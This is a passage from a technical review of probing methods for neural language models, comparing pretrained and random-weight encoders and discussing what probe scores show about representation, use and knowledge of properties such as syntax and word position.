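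The shuffled copies are most informative in the CARP-76M row. Pretraining raised the score by 0.28 over the random copies, and copies with shuffled pretrained weights kept 0.21 of that gain. Three quarters of the apparent learning therefore came from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement. This did not hold on another GB1 test, where shuffled copies of CARP-640M scored 0.69 and random copies scored 0.83.

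Last-layer scores can't show how advanced a network's learned features are, so Li and colleagues also probed every other layer and, for CARP, earlier checkpoints from pretraining. On secondary structure, scores kept rising with depth and with further pretraining. On melting temperature and four other tasks, the pretrained networks beat both kinds of control, but most of the gain came within the first three to five layers, even in networks with more than thirty. Later checkpoints did not consistently improve scores on these tasks. The useful features from pretraining were therefore probably simple ones that the networks learned early. Fully retrained networks scored higher on several of these tasks, so the scores still had room to improve.

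### Floors, ceilings and the range between them

Scores from different datasets are hard to compare, because one dataset may give away more of the answer than another. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each probe score against two reference points. Let T be the property, O a chosen set of simple input features, and I the full input. The reference points are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

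ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is the variance of the property across the data. Var(T | O) is the variance that remains once one knows the simple features, and E averages it over examples. The floor is therefore the highest R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the highest that any could reach from the full input. A poor probe can still score below the floor. The normalised score is

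U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg calls the denominator the headroom. A raw score of 0.6 gives U = 0.83 if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling 0.7, but only 0.125 if the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling 0.95.

Headroom can disappear because the floor rises to the ceiling, when the property comes to depend only on the simple features, or because the ceiling falls to the floor, when the input no longer contains any information about the property beyond those features.

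Garg tested the method on a task where he could calculate both reference points exactly. Small transformers received the results of 32 simulated studies of the same effect, along with each study's sampling variance. To combine the studies well, a network has to infer how much the true effect varies from one study to the next. The probe predicted a quantity that depends on this variation. When the studies became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so U went from 0.78 to 0.82. The network was recovering about the same share of what could still be inferred from the data, although R² alone made its vectors look worse.

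The ceiling applies to untrained encoders as well, since no encoder can add information to its input, so a random encoder's score can be normalised too. This is useful because a high normalised score for the pretrained encoder shows that the probe got more from the encoder than from the simple features, but not whether the architecture or training supplied it. For example, with a ceiling of 1, the invented patterns 0.60/0.90/0.91 and 0.60/0.62/0.91 both give the pretrained encoder U = 0.775, but the random encoder gets 0.75 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

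### Published probes against an input floor

Garg then calculated floors for four well-known claims about what networks represent. For the language models, the simple features were counts of short runs of letters and, in two cases, short runs of words in the model's input. For Othello, they were summaries of the moves. He trained predictors on these features without any language model, using the probes' training data, and set the ceiling to 1. The table gives R² for places and accuracy for the rest.

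| Property | Floor | Probe | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of world places, Llama-2-70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of US places, Llama-2-70B | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Coordinates of New York City places, Llama-2-70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello board, black/white/empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, mine/theirs/empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
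| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that the Llama-2 language models represent where places are. Spelling alone explains a surprising amount of this, partly because some names include the location, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". For places across the world or the United States, the probes still recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom. Within New York City, Llama-2-70B matched the floor, and the smaller Llama-2-7B scored 0.22, well below it. Many of the New York names contain boroughs or numbers, and better use of these cues could explain the larger model's lead as well as the earlier suggestion that larger models form maps of cities.

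For Othello, the floor used a board on which discs never flip. With black/white/empty labels, the linear probe scored below this floor, so it gave no evidence that the network tracks flips. Its score relative to the floor was −0.30, but this exaggerates the shortfall because the floor was nonlinear. Against a linear floor, the score was −0.07. With the mine/theirs/empty labels that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used to find the board, the probe passed the test easily, capturing 92% of the headroom.

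The claim about truth comes from Marks and Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that a single direction in a language model's vectors separates true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, the wording alone predicts truth little better than chance. The exceptions are two sets of number comparisons with floors of 0.97 and 0.99, so a high score on them is weak evidence for a truth direction. Testing the same probes on a different subject is more informative, because the wording cues no longer apply. Probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where the floor was at chance. Probes did badly in other transfers, such as from "larger than" statements to "smaller than" ones, where they scored 0.07 with a 13-billion-weight model and 0.55 with the 70-billion-weight one. The floor there was 0.00 because every wording cue had reversed, and Garg does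 not normalise scores in such cases.

In 2024, Chen, Wu and colleagues reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal states. Each main probe scored within the margin of error of its floor. Language models generated the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute shows in the wording by design. The scores therefore don't settle whether the chatbot forms a picture of its user. Also, a floor of 0.98 leaves only 0.02 above it, so a difference of 0.01 in the raw score changes the normalised score by 0.5.

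All of these results depend on which simple features count as the floor. In Othello, a floor based only on the move number and the tile's position scored 0.62, and a nonlinear probe for black and white then recovered 72% of the headroom. When the floor was the board without flips, the same probe recovered 45%. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at any scores and reporting several floors, from poor to rich. A predictor could also use the text far better than letter counts do, which would raise the floor and lower the normalised scores. Setting the ceiling to 1 lowers positive scores, so the two errors partly offset each other, by an unknown amount.

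A probe can also fall below the floor because the encoder has discarded input that would help predict the property, even if it has added something new. Conditional probing allows for this by giving a probe the simple features and the encoder's vectors together and measuring the gain over the features alone. In Othello the gain was −0.001 for black and white and 0.18 for mine and theirs, which agrees with the normalised scores.

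Garg's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026. It compares the published probes with the input text, not with random encoders, so it doesn't show how much of their remaining advantage probes on an untrained copy would also have. It also doesn't test whether the networks use what the probes read.

### Description length and Bayesian evidence

When accuracies tie, one can still measure how easily the probe reached them. Voita and Titov train a probe on a small block of examples, then penalize it by −log₂ p bits for each label in the next block, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. They then add that block to the training data and repeat. For part of speech, the total was 192 kilobits with ELMo's first layer and 294 with its random counterpart, although the accuracies were close. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) uses Bayesian evidence, which is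 the probability a probe gives to all the labels, averaged over its possible weights. Each encoder's score is the highest evidence in a family of probes, because different encoders turned out to suit different probes. Both measures give better scores when a property is easy to extract. To find out whether the input, the architecture or training made it easy, one still has to apply the same measure to the raw features and the random encoder.

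### Languages invented for the test

No one can list every cue in natural text that might help a probe. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by pretraining networks from scratch on two invented languages. Both languages consist of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or", "not" and brackets.

The two languages contain the same formulas and differ only in what the formulas mean. In the transparent language, each part of a formula has the same value wherever it appears. In the context-dependent language, "(not T)" also changes every T in the neighbouring branch to F, so "((not T) or T)" is true in the transparent language and false in the context-dependent one.

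Wu and colleagues trained the networks on about 819 million lines of the form a=b, in which both formulas had the same value. No line stated that a formula equalled T or F. A probe then predicted from the vectors of two new formulas whether their values matched. The researchers used a simple probe and one that could also use every token through attention. They also tested the networks without a probe, by checking whether T or F got the higher probability in a blank whose correct answer depended on the formula's value. The figures are percentages, with chance at 50.

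| Network | Language | Random, simple probe | Pretrained, simple probe | Pretrained, attention probe | Pretrained, direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | Transparent | 49.9 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 design | Context-dependent | 50.0 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 91.1 |
| RoBERTa design | Transparent | 50.0 | 50.1 | 63.8 | 95.4 |
| RoBERTa design | Context-dependent | 49.9 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 50.4 |

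The random networks stayed at chance in both languages, including with the attention probe. The architecture and the probe alone could not produce the high scores, even with a million pairs to train the probe. The formulas contain all the information needed, so the random networks and the probe failed to extract it. A probe on simple symbol counts would complete the comparison, since a formula with many "and"s may be more likely to be false.

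For the GPT-2 design, context dependence lowered the pretrained model's score by 19 points and left the random model's unchanged. Wu and colleagues conclude that transparency makes meaning easier to learn. But the added rule also gives the network one more operation to carry out, so part of the drop may come from the harder task rather than from context dependence itself.

They also varied the pretraining data while keeping the architecture and the transparent language fixed. When the GPT-2 design was pretrained only on lines of the form a=b, the probe scored 50.5%, no better than with random weights. Adding each line in reverse, as b=a, made no difference. Adding lines that equate a formula with itself raised the score to 92.7%, and adding both kinds raised it to 98.8%. This is more specific evidence than a comparison with a random encoder, because it shows which lines in the training data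 raised the score. It requires pretraining the network several times, which is practical for networks of 87 million weights but rarely for large ones.

The RoBERTa design produced a misleading tie in the transparent language, with simple-probe scores of 50.0 and 50.1, even though the pretrained network could evaluate formulas with 95.4% accuracy when tested directly. The attention probe reached 63.8% on the pretrained network, and extra linear layers raised that to 83.4%, while the random network stayed at chance. In the context-dependent language, the same design also failed the direct test, which makes it more plausible that the network had not learned the meanings.

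Wu and colleagues then used probes on two existing English models, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, to predict whether replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with "the first person in space" can change a sentence's meaning. It can after "She wants to meet", because she may not know that they are the same person, but not after a verb such as "speaks". On simple sentences the probes were 100% accurate with both models, but a list of verbs would have scored 100% too, because the verb alone determined the answer. They therefore joined a clause of each kind in every sentence, so that the verbs no longer predicted the answer, and accuracy dropped to 50.4% with GPT-2-XL and 51.0% with BERT-large. Rewriting the test sentences lowers the input floor, so it doesn't have to be subtracted afterwards. The low scores may still understate what the models represent, since a similar probe also scored at chance on the RoBERTa design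 that could evaluate the formulas.

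## Does a model know what its architecture supplies?

Comparing probe scores from random and pretrained networks can show that a property comes from the architecture, but not whether the pretrained network knows it. For example, a probe can predict a word's position from the activations of an untrained causal transformer. Whether the network knows that position depends on what knowing requires beyond containing the information.

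### Four claims about a property

Someone who reports a good probe score might mean any of four things, each stronger than the last:

- The network's state carries information about the property, so a perfect reader of the state would be less uncertain about it.
- A particular probe can decode the property from the state, given a certain number of labelled examples.
- The network uses the information, which means that its output depends on it in a way that helps with the network's task.
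- The network knows the property. Philosophers disagree about what this takes, but most would ask at least that the information be accurate and guide what the network does.

The second claim implies the first. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, relies on this to test for information with a probe. Let H(Z) be the entropy of the property and L the probe's average penalty on new examples, where the penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. Then the state h carries at least this much information about the property:

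I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the entropy of the subject's number, H(Z), is 1 bit. A probe with an average penalty of 0.3 bits then shows that the state carries at least 0.7 bits of information about the number. A weak probe may miss information that the state carries.

A random encoder nearly always satisfies the first claim and often the second, but the third is harder. A random language model's output depends on its states, since changing a vector changes the probabilities it gives to the next word. But those probabilities are no better than guesses before or after the change, so the information does not improve its predictions. If knowing requires use, the random model does not satisfy the fourth claim either.

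### Information that a network does not need

Trained networks also contain information they have no use for. Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some encoders, they kept only training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help these encoders choose an answer, because it never varied. The researchers then trained a probe to tell past from present tense, and did the same with encoders trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment with singular and plural subjects and objects. These are the probe's percentages for an LSTM whose states they averaged over the sentence, with chance at 50:

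| Property | Pretrained embeddings, property varied | Pretrained embeddings, property constant | Random starting embeddings, property varied | Random starting embeddings, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probe scored almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task. Its scores fell when the embeddings started out random and were then adjusted in training, but they stayed above chance. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that revealed the property in its test sentences did not appear in its training sentences.

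In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues replaced real language with pairs of strings made of the letters a, b and c, and trained an encoder to determine whether both strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings, regardless of the answer. A probe could still identify the strings that contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. Encoders with fewer units did the main task equally well but kept less information about the c, so spare capacity may partly explain why encoders keep information the task doesn't require.

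These encoders were LSTMs and sums of word embeddings, so the figures may not carry over to transformers. The figures also don't show whether training added the unneeded information or random weights had already preserved it. Either way, a probe's success does not establish that an encoder uses a property, because this probe succeeded on one that could not have helped the encoder with its task.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain activity. In a typical experiment, a person in a scanner looks at two kinds of picture, and a linear classifier learns to tell from the recorded activity which kind the person saw. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is their name for an inference often drawn from such results, that if information can be decoded from a pattern of activity, there is strong evidence that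 the pattern represents it.

One of their cases concerns the direction in which something moves across a person's view. Most cells in a visual area called MT+ respond to direction, while fewer than half of the cells in V1 do. Yet in one experiment, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from MT+. Someone judging by decoding accuracy alone would wrongly conclude that V1 has the larger share of direction-sensitive cells. Decoding can also miss information that an area represents. Recordings from single cells in monkeys show that certain areas strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but a classifier could not decode this from scans of the same areas.

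The usual defence of the dictum is that a linear classifier resembles the way one neuron reads others, so the brain can use whatever the classifier can extract. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between the conditions, including differences that the brain ignores. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* makes a related point with a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Decoding worked because the two notations map systematically onto each other, even though they represent numbers differently.

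Part of this argument doesn't apply to artificial networks. A scanner averages over many cells, and some of the decodable differences in V1 may come from that averaging. In a network, researchers can record every activation exactly and change it to see what happens. But a linear probe can still pick up information that the network itself doesn't use. Random encoders show this more clearly than brains do, because a random language model hasn't learned a way of reading its own states that the probe could imitate.

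### The argument that only learned states represent

Philosophers often treat using information, rather than just carrying it, as a step towards representation. Smoke carries information about fire but, unlike a belief, it can't be mistaken about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind? (2024)* observes that if representing something were just a matter of carrying information about it, nothing in particular would stop language models from representing the world. But on this view random encoders would also represent nearly every property of a sentence, because they preserve almost everything in their input.

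Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, avoids this by adding a history. For him, a belief is an internal structure that has acquired the role of carrying certain information through learning, and a false belief is a case in which the structure fails in that role. By 1988 he had made the account more specific. A state represents a condition if it has the function of indicating it, and it gets this function when learning gives it control over some behaviour because it indicates the condition. Applied to encoders, the argument runs as follows:

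1. A state represents a property only if it has the function of indicating that property.
2. A state gets this function when learning gives it control over an output because it indicates the property.
3. No learning has given the states of a random encoder control over anything.
4. So a random encoder carries information without representing anything.

Dretske wrote about animals, but ordinary network training fits the second step fairly well. Suppose an output y = wh depends on one internal number h through a weight w, and the correct output is t. To reduce the squared error ½(t − y)², training changes the weight by

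Δw = η E[(t − y)h]

where η is the step size and E averages over the training examples. If w starts at zero, then y is zero and the first change is η E[th]. When t and h both average zero, E[th] is their covariance. So h gains control over the output to the extent that it varies with the correct answer. If it does so only because it varies with word position, training has given h control because it indicates position.

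In Dretske's account, learning gives a signal its function, but the signal must already carry the information for learning to pick it out. A signal supplied by the architecture is a good candidate for this. Word position, for example, might be equally decodable from a random transformer and a pretrained one, yet only the pretrained one would represent it, because its later layers have learned to rely on the signal. Equal probe scores would correctly indicate that both models carry the information, but they wouldn't measure whether it has acquired a function.

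The account also implies that not everything in a trained network is a representation. The encoders that Ravichander and colleagues trained on strings carried information about the letter c, but using it would not have improved their answers during training.

Under Dretske's strict definition, a state indicates a fact only if it guarantees that fact under normal background conditions. The position signal in a random transformer is too noisy to meet this definition, particularly far into a text. But *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* mentions that other notions of carrying information need not be so strict, and the argument above works with a looser one.

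### Innate structure in animals

The second step of the argument looks too narrow, because animals seem to have representations that they never learned. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things without being taught to. If it snaps at a pellet, it seems natural to say that some state in its brain wrongly indicated food. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, held that instincts like this are innate, meaning that animals inherit them rather than acquiring them from particular encounters with the environment. According to *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, his wider theory collapsed in the mid-twentieth century. The objection doesn't depend on that theory, because it needs only one unlearned behaviour that a representation controls.

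The common reply is that evolution supplies the function. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, defines representations as states whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways appropriate to certain conditions. On this view, the frog's state represents food (or perhaps small, dark, moving things, which is an old dispute) because ancestors with such a state caught more flies. According to the abstract of *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, Dretske's later work also appealed to biological functions. But inheritance alone does not make a state a representation, since a simple reflex may not need one. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* assumes that a representation must be more than just a stage in a rigid sequence from stimulus to response.

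If evolution can do what learning does, perhaps researchers' selection of the transformer can too. They kept it because it gave good results, and abandoned many other architectures. Harding remarks that selection operates on populations of models, and that less successful ones quickly become obsolete. If the comparison holds, a property that nearly every random transformer makes available would be like a trait that every frog inherits, and a transformer might represent it before any training.

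The comparison works only if people kept the architecture because of that property. Selection often preserves features that played no part in it. Hearts make a noise, for example, but animals with hearts survived because hearts pump blood, so the noise has no function. Designers stop each word from attending to later ones because the network must learn to predict the next word without seeing it. The position signal in a random transformer is a side effect of this restriction, like the noise of the heart. If a designer left out position embeddings because the side effect made them unnecessary, this objection would not apply to that design.

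Position embeddings differ because designers add them to mark position. Dretske accepted that a designer can supply a function like this. A thermostat's metal strip represents temperature because its designer gave it the job of indicating temperature. By the same reasoning, a position embedding of fixed design represents position in a transformer with random weights, and the claim that only learned states represent is false. But nobody concludes that a thermostat knows how warm the room is. Its designer supplied the function, and it uses the reading only to switch the heating. So evolution and design weaken the argument about representation, but they don't make it more plausible that a random network knows something.

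A stranger objection applies to any account based on history. Suppose someone draws random weights and happens to get exactly the weights of a pretrained model. The two networks would give the same output for every input and the same result in every probing and editing experiment. Yet on Dretske's account, only the pretrained one would represent word position. Defenders can accept this because they take functions to explain why a state is there, and only chance explains the state in the random network. Critics will say that researchers studying networks don't need a distinction that no experiment on the networks could detect.

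### Harding's three criteria

The criteria in Harding's paper can be tested on a network as it is now. She takes them from several philosophical accounts and treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. A pattern of states represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three conditions:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
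- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

A probe that succeeds on new examples satisfies the first. To test the second, a researcher edits the state so that probes become less certain about the property, while their predictions of other properties stay about the same. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the state, so Harding wants the edit to work on every successful probe that might plausibly read it as they do. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If it used the subject's grammatical number, removing that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model switched to "was", the edit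 would have disturbed tense, and the result would not be evidence about number.

The third test starts from the model's mistakes. Suppose BERT has been further trained to judge grammar, and it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. Editing its internal state towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

A random language model can pass the first test but fails the second, because it performs no task well enough for an edit to make it worse in the expected way. If someone trains a read-out on top, such as a part-of-speech tagger on a random LSTM, the combined system does perform a task, and the tagger uses the information the random states carry. Damaging that information would make the tagging worse, and correcting a misleading state would improve it. The random states can therefore meet all three criteria relative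 to tagging. They could even qualify on Dretske's account, since training the tagger gave them control over an output. Only the system that includes the read-out has learned something, though, and in a probing experiment the read-out is the probe.

For position in a pretrained transformer, the first criterion is easy to meet and the second takes more work. One signal of position is the spread of the numbers in each vector, which shrinks as the vector averages over more words. A researcher could rescale all vectors to the same spread and see whether predictions that depend on word order get worse. Fainter signals would remain, so the researcher would also need new probes to confirm that position had become harder to decode.

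The same signal could be used to test for misrepresentation. In a repetitive passage, the average covers fewer different words, so its spread shrinks more slowly and a late word's vector resembles that of an earlier word. A random transformer would produce the same misleading vector, but with no consequences. If a trained transformer relies on the signal, it should treat late words in repetitive text as if they came earlier, and correcting the spread should improve its predictions.

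*Representation in large language models (2025)* leaves out the third criterion, that error be possible, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. It also favors a general account that does not depend on a chosen task. Such an account would exclude some verdicts that Harding's framework allows, for example that a random encoder's states represent parts of speech relative to a tagger someone happened to attach.

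### Standards for belief

Harding is concerned with representations inside components of a network, not with what the network as a whole believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose requirements for the stronger claim. They look for an internal state that marks statements as true or false, and call it belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards:

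- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on settled questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: they are logically consistent, they survive rephrasing, and they extend to combinations of statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading them works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on them in deciding what to output.

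To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein describe someone about to go out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushed the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model had relied on the state. Herrmann and Levinstein don't list misrepresentation separately, because a state that can mark a statement as true can also mark it wrongly.

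A probe on a random encoder can meet some of these standards, at least in part. Suppose the probe marks a statement as false if it contains "not" and as true otherwise. Random weights should preserve enough of the wording for this. The probe marks "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" differently, as coherence requires, and it does so for every subject, as uniformity requires. It also handles "and" correctly, because a combined statement contains "not" whenever one of its parts does. It fails on "or", marking "Paris is not in France or Proust was a French author" as false even though it marks the second half as true.

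Accuracy exposes the trick sooner, because the probe is right only half the time if half of the statements of each kind are true. A random encoder can't easily do better on facts about the world, since nothing in the sentence "Paris is in France" reveals that it is true. If its embeddings are also random, the encoder contains no information from other text, so the probe would have to learn each fact from its training labels. Number comparisons are an exception, because the statement contains everything needed to check it. Part of speech is also easier than facts about the world, as a probe can largely work it out from neighbouring words. Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth either, because other properties can coincide with truth in a dataset, as Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier tests of truth probes showed.

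The standards for belief don't fit word position well. A vector's position is not a statement, so it has no negation or rephrasing to be consistent with. Herrmann and Levinstein say that coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic properties in general. A trained transformer might represent position by Harding's criteria without believing anything about it. Similarly, the human visual system judges distance from the small difference between the two eyes' images, but hardly anyone could say how large that difference is. It would be better evidence of knowledge if the model could also answer questions about where a word stood and combine that with other facts.

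### When the origin of the information does not matter

Some purposes require none of these distinctions. Engineers who build brain–machine interfaces decode a person's brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. Ritchie and colleagues point out that these engineers pay little attention to whether the brain decodes its own signals in the same way. The decoder works if the cursor or limb moves as the person intends. Similarly, Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, in a 2013 paper quoted in Discover's *fMRI more voxels more problems*, object to the claim that a brain region represents some information but not to the claim that it can predict behaviour.

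The same reasoning applies to language models. Ravichander and colleagues accept that what an encoder's vectors contain is worth knowing when other systems will use them, regardless of how the information got there. Someone who monitors a model could likewise say that a probe that reliably predicts bad output is useful whether training, the architecture or the probe's own labels made the prediction possible. Herrmann and Levinstein's case for uniformity is similarly practical, since a uniform representation would let people read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answer.

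This is right about prediction, but it matters what the monitor has to predict. If it has to recognise something in the text, such as its language or topic, a signal supplied by the architecture is as good as a learned one. If a random encoder does equally well, a simple classifier on the text may even be enough, without the model. But if the monitor has to predict what this particular model will do, a tie with a random encoder is a warning that the probe may be using only information from the prompt. Two models with different training can respond differently to the same prompt, and a monitor that relies on the prompt alone would give the same reading for both.

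## What follows for the claim that a language model knows syntax?

People often argue that a language model knows syntax because a probe can predict grammatical labels, such as a word's part of speech or its relation to the verb, from the model's vectors. If the probe does as well on a random encoder, its score no longer supports that conclusion. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) defended this use of probes by attributing such matching scores to the test data.

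### Test words that the probe has already seen

Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained probes on BERT, on a similar model, RoBERTa, and on copies of both with fully random weights, using 17 datasets for ten tasks. Many test items also occur in the training data, so a probe can classify them correctly by memorising that data. They classed 90% to 98% of the test items in three part-of-speech datasets as memorisable, but only 3% in a dataset about how two nouns are related. They then removed the memorisable items and scored the same probes on the rest.

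The table gives percentages for BERT with a linear probe. The scores before removal follow from the percentage losses that the paper reports.

| Task | Pretrained, all items | Random, all items | Pretrained, after removal | Random, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.4 | 63.5 | 79.7 | 25.9 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 96.8 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 54.3 |
| Type of grammatical relation between two words | 76.0 | 46.1 | 69.4 | 32.6 |
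| Whether two words have a direct grammatical relation | 69.7 | 66.4 | 66.5 | 62.7 |
| Which noun a pronoun refers to | 50.6 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 49.7 |

Removing the memorisable items widened the gap between BERT and its random copy on part of speech from 31 points to 54. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random copies lost a larger share of their accuracy than the pretrained models did. This is good evidence that probes on random encoders rely more on memory than probes on pretrained ones. It is weaker evidence that memorisation explains the ties in earlier work, because BERT and its random copy were already far apart on part of speech before the items were removed.

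The filtered scores probably also exaggerate the random encoder's weakness. Ray Choudhury and Kalra define an item as memorisable if it appears in the training data with only one label. Figures as high as 98% are hard to reconcile with that definition, since common words such as "play" have several tags. The filter may instead have removed every word that had appeared with the correct tag, leaving new words and words that had appeared only with other tags. A probe that has memorised its training words will necessarily mislabel the words it saw only with other tags. Holding out randomly selected words would have been a fairer test.

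The two encoders remain close in the last two rows after filtering, for different reasons. On pronouns, both are at chance, so we learn little about either from the tie. The linear probe is poorly suited to detecting whether two words are related, because it receives the average of their vectors and its score is therefore the average of a separate score for each word. It can learn that verbs tend to have many relations, but it can't compare a particular verb with a particular noun. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two words, and using one increased the pretrained model's lead after filtering from 3.9 points to 6.6.

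Ray Choudhury and Kalra also doubt that description length adds any information beyond accuracy on large datasets. They point out that the length of the probe's description depends on its number of weights and the number of examples, which are the same for both encoders. But the total description length also includes a penalty for labels the probe predicts badly, and this penalty differs between the encoders.

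### What happens when the context changes

Grammar concerns how words relate to one another, so a good test should show whether the probe's score depends on the surrounding words. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, using 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each task, a probe predicts the case, gender, number or tense of one word in a sentence. For example, it has to label "read" as past tense in "I read your letter yesterday". Each task has 2,000 training examples, and no target word in the test set is also a target in the training set.

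They probed two models, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and then repeated the experiment with altered sentences, training a new probe each time. These are the average percentages of correct labels:

| What the probe's vectors come from | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, normal sentence | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Pretrained model, two words hidden on each side | 86.0 | 87.9 |
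| Pretrained model, other words shuffled | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| Pretrained model, target word hidden | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| Random layers on trained embeddings, normal sentence | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Fully random model, normal sentence | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| No model, most common label | 41.0 | 41.0 |

The fully random models did much better than always guessing the most common label, even though the target words were new. Word pieces are a likely explanation. Multilingual BERT splits the average target word into about three pieces, and the probe usually reads the last one, which often contains the ending. A plural ending can recur on many nouns, so the probe can memorise which label goes with that ending's random vector.

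Acs and colleagues report that probes on the random models scored about the same as probes on those models' own embedding layers, so the random layers contributed nothing. They may even have lowered the score, because a probe on multilingual BERT's trained embeddings scores about 80%, but only 73.5% when random layers are added on top. This result alone does not show that the pretrained layers do anything grammatical. They might only be better at recognising word forms.

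The altered sentences are more informative because they show what the scores depend on. Hiding or shuffling the context lowered the pretrained models' scores by four to six points but changed the random models' scores by less than one. Probes on the random models were therefore classifying isolated words, while probes on the pretrained models were also using the rest of the sentence. This difference would matter even if the two scores had been equal. It is clearest when the target word is hidden. A probe on the pretrained model then has only the context, yet it is more accurate than a probe on random layers that receive the whole sentence.

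This seems to conflict with Zhang and Bowman's result, in which a random LSTM layer did help the probe use neighbouring words. The architecture probably explains the difference. An LSTM gives more weight to recent words, while a random transformer's attention averages all the words almost equally, so each neighbour contributes only about a twentieth of the average in a 20-word sentence. Acs and colleagues also gave their probes far fewer examples from which to learn to use such a weak signal.

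The results for individual languages make it unlikely that shuffled text disrupts a trained network only because it is unlike anything in pretraining. Such general disruption would not follow each language's grammar as closely as these results do. Hindi and Urdu often mark a noun's case with a separate word after it, and hiding the two words after the noun reduced accuracy on case by over 20%, while hiding the two words before it had almost no effect. In Finnish and its relatives, which mark case with an ending on the noun itself, hiding the context hardly mattered.

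However, an LSTM that read the sentence letter by letter averaged 85.0% without pretraining, using only the 2,000 labelled examples. Multilingual BERT scored just 5.4 points higher than this demanding input-only baseline. Most of what these tasks measure can therefore be learned from the labelled examples. The pretrained model's clearest advantage is on properties such as case in Slavic languages, where one ending can stand for several cases.

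### Pretraining on tasks that seem to have nothing to do with language

If pretraining teaches grammar, we might expect the choice of pretraining task to matter. BERT's usual task is to predict words hidden from it. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, pretrained BERT on the same text with other tasks. One was to predict only the first character of the hidden word. Another was to predict the remainder when the sum of the numeric codes that computers assign to the word's characters is divided by 5. A third was to predict which of five labels the hidden word had been given at random.

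Alajrami and Aletras then probed the models with standard tests. The results below are percentages, and the untrained network's scores come from an earlier study they cite.

| Probing test | Untrained | Random labels | Character sum | First character | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the sentence's grammatical tree | 29.8 | 39.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 41.5 |
| Main phrases of the sentence | 55.2 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 81.1 | 76.9 |
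| Whether two adjacent words have been swapped | 50.1 | 68.9 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 67.4 | 74.3 | 89.1 | 88.9 | 87.4 |
| Whether a word has been replaced by another | 50.6 | 50.4 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 61.7 |

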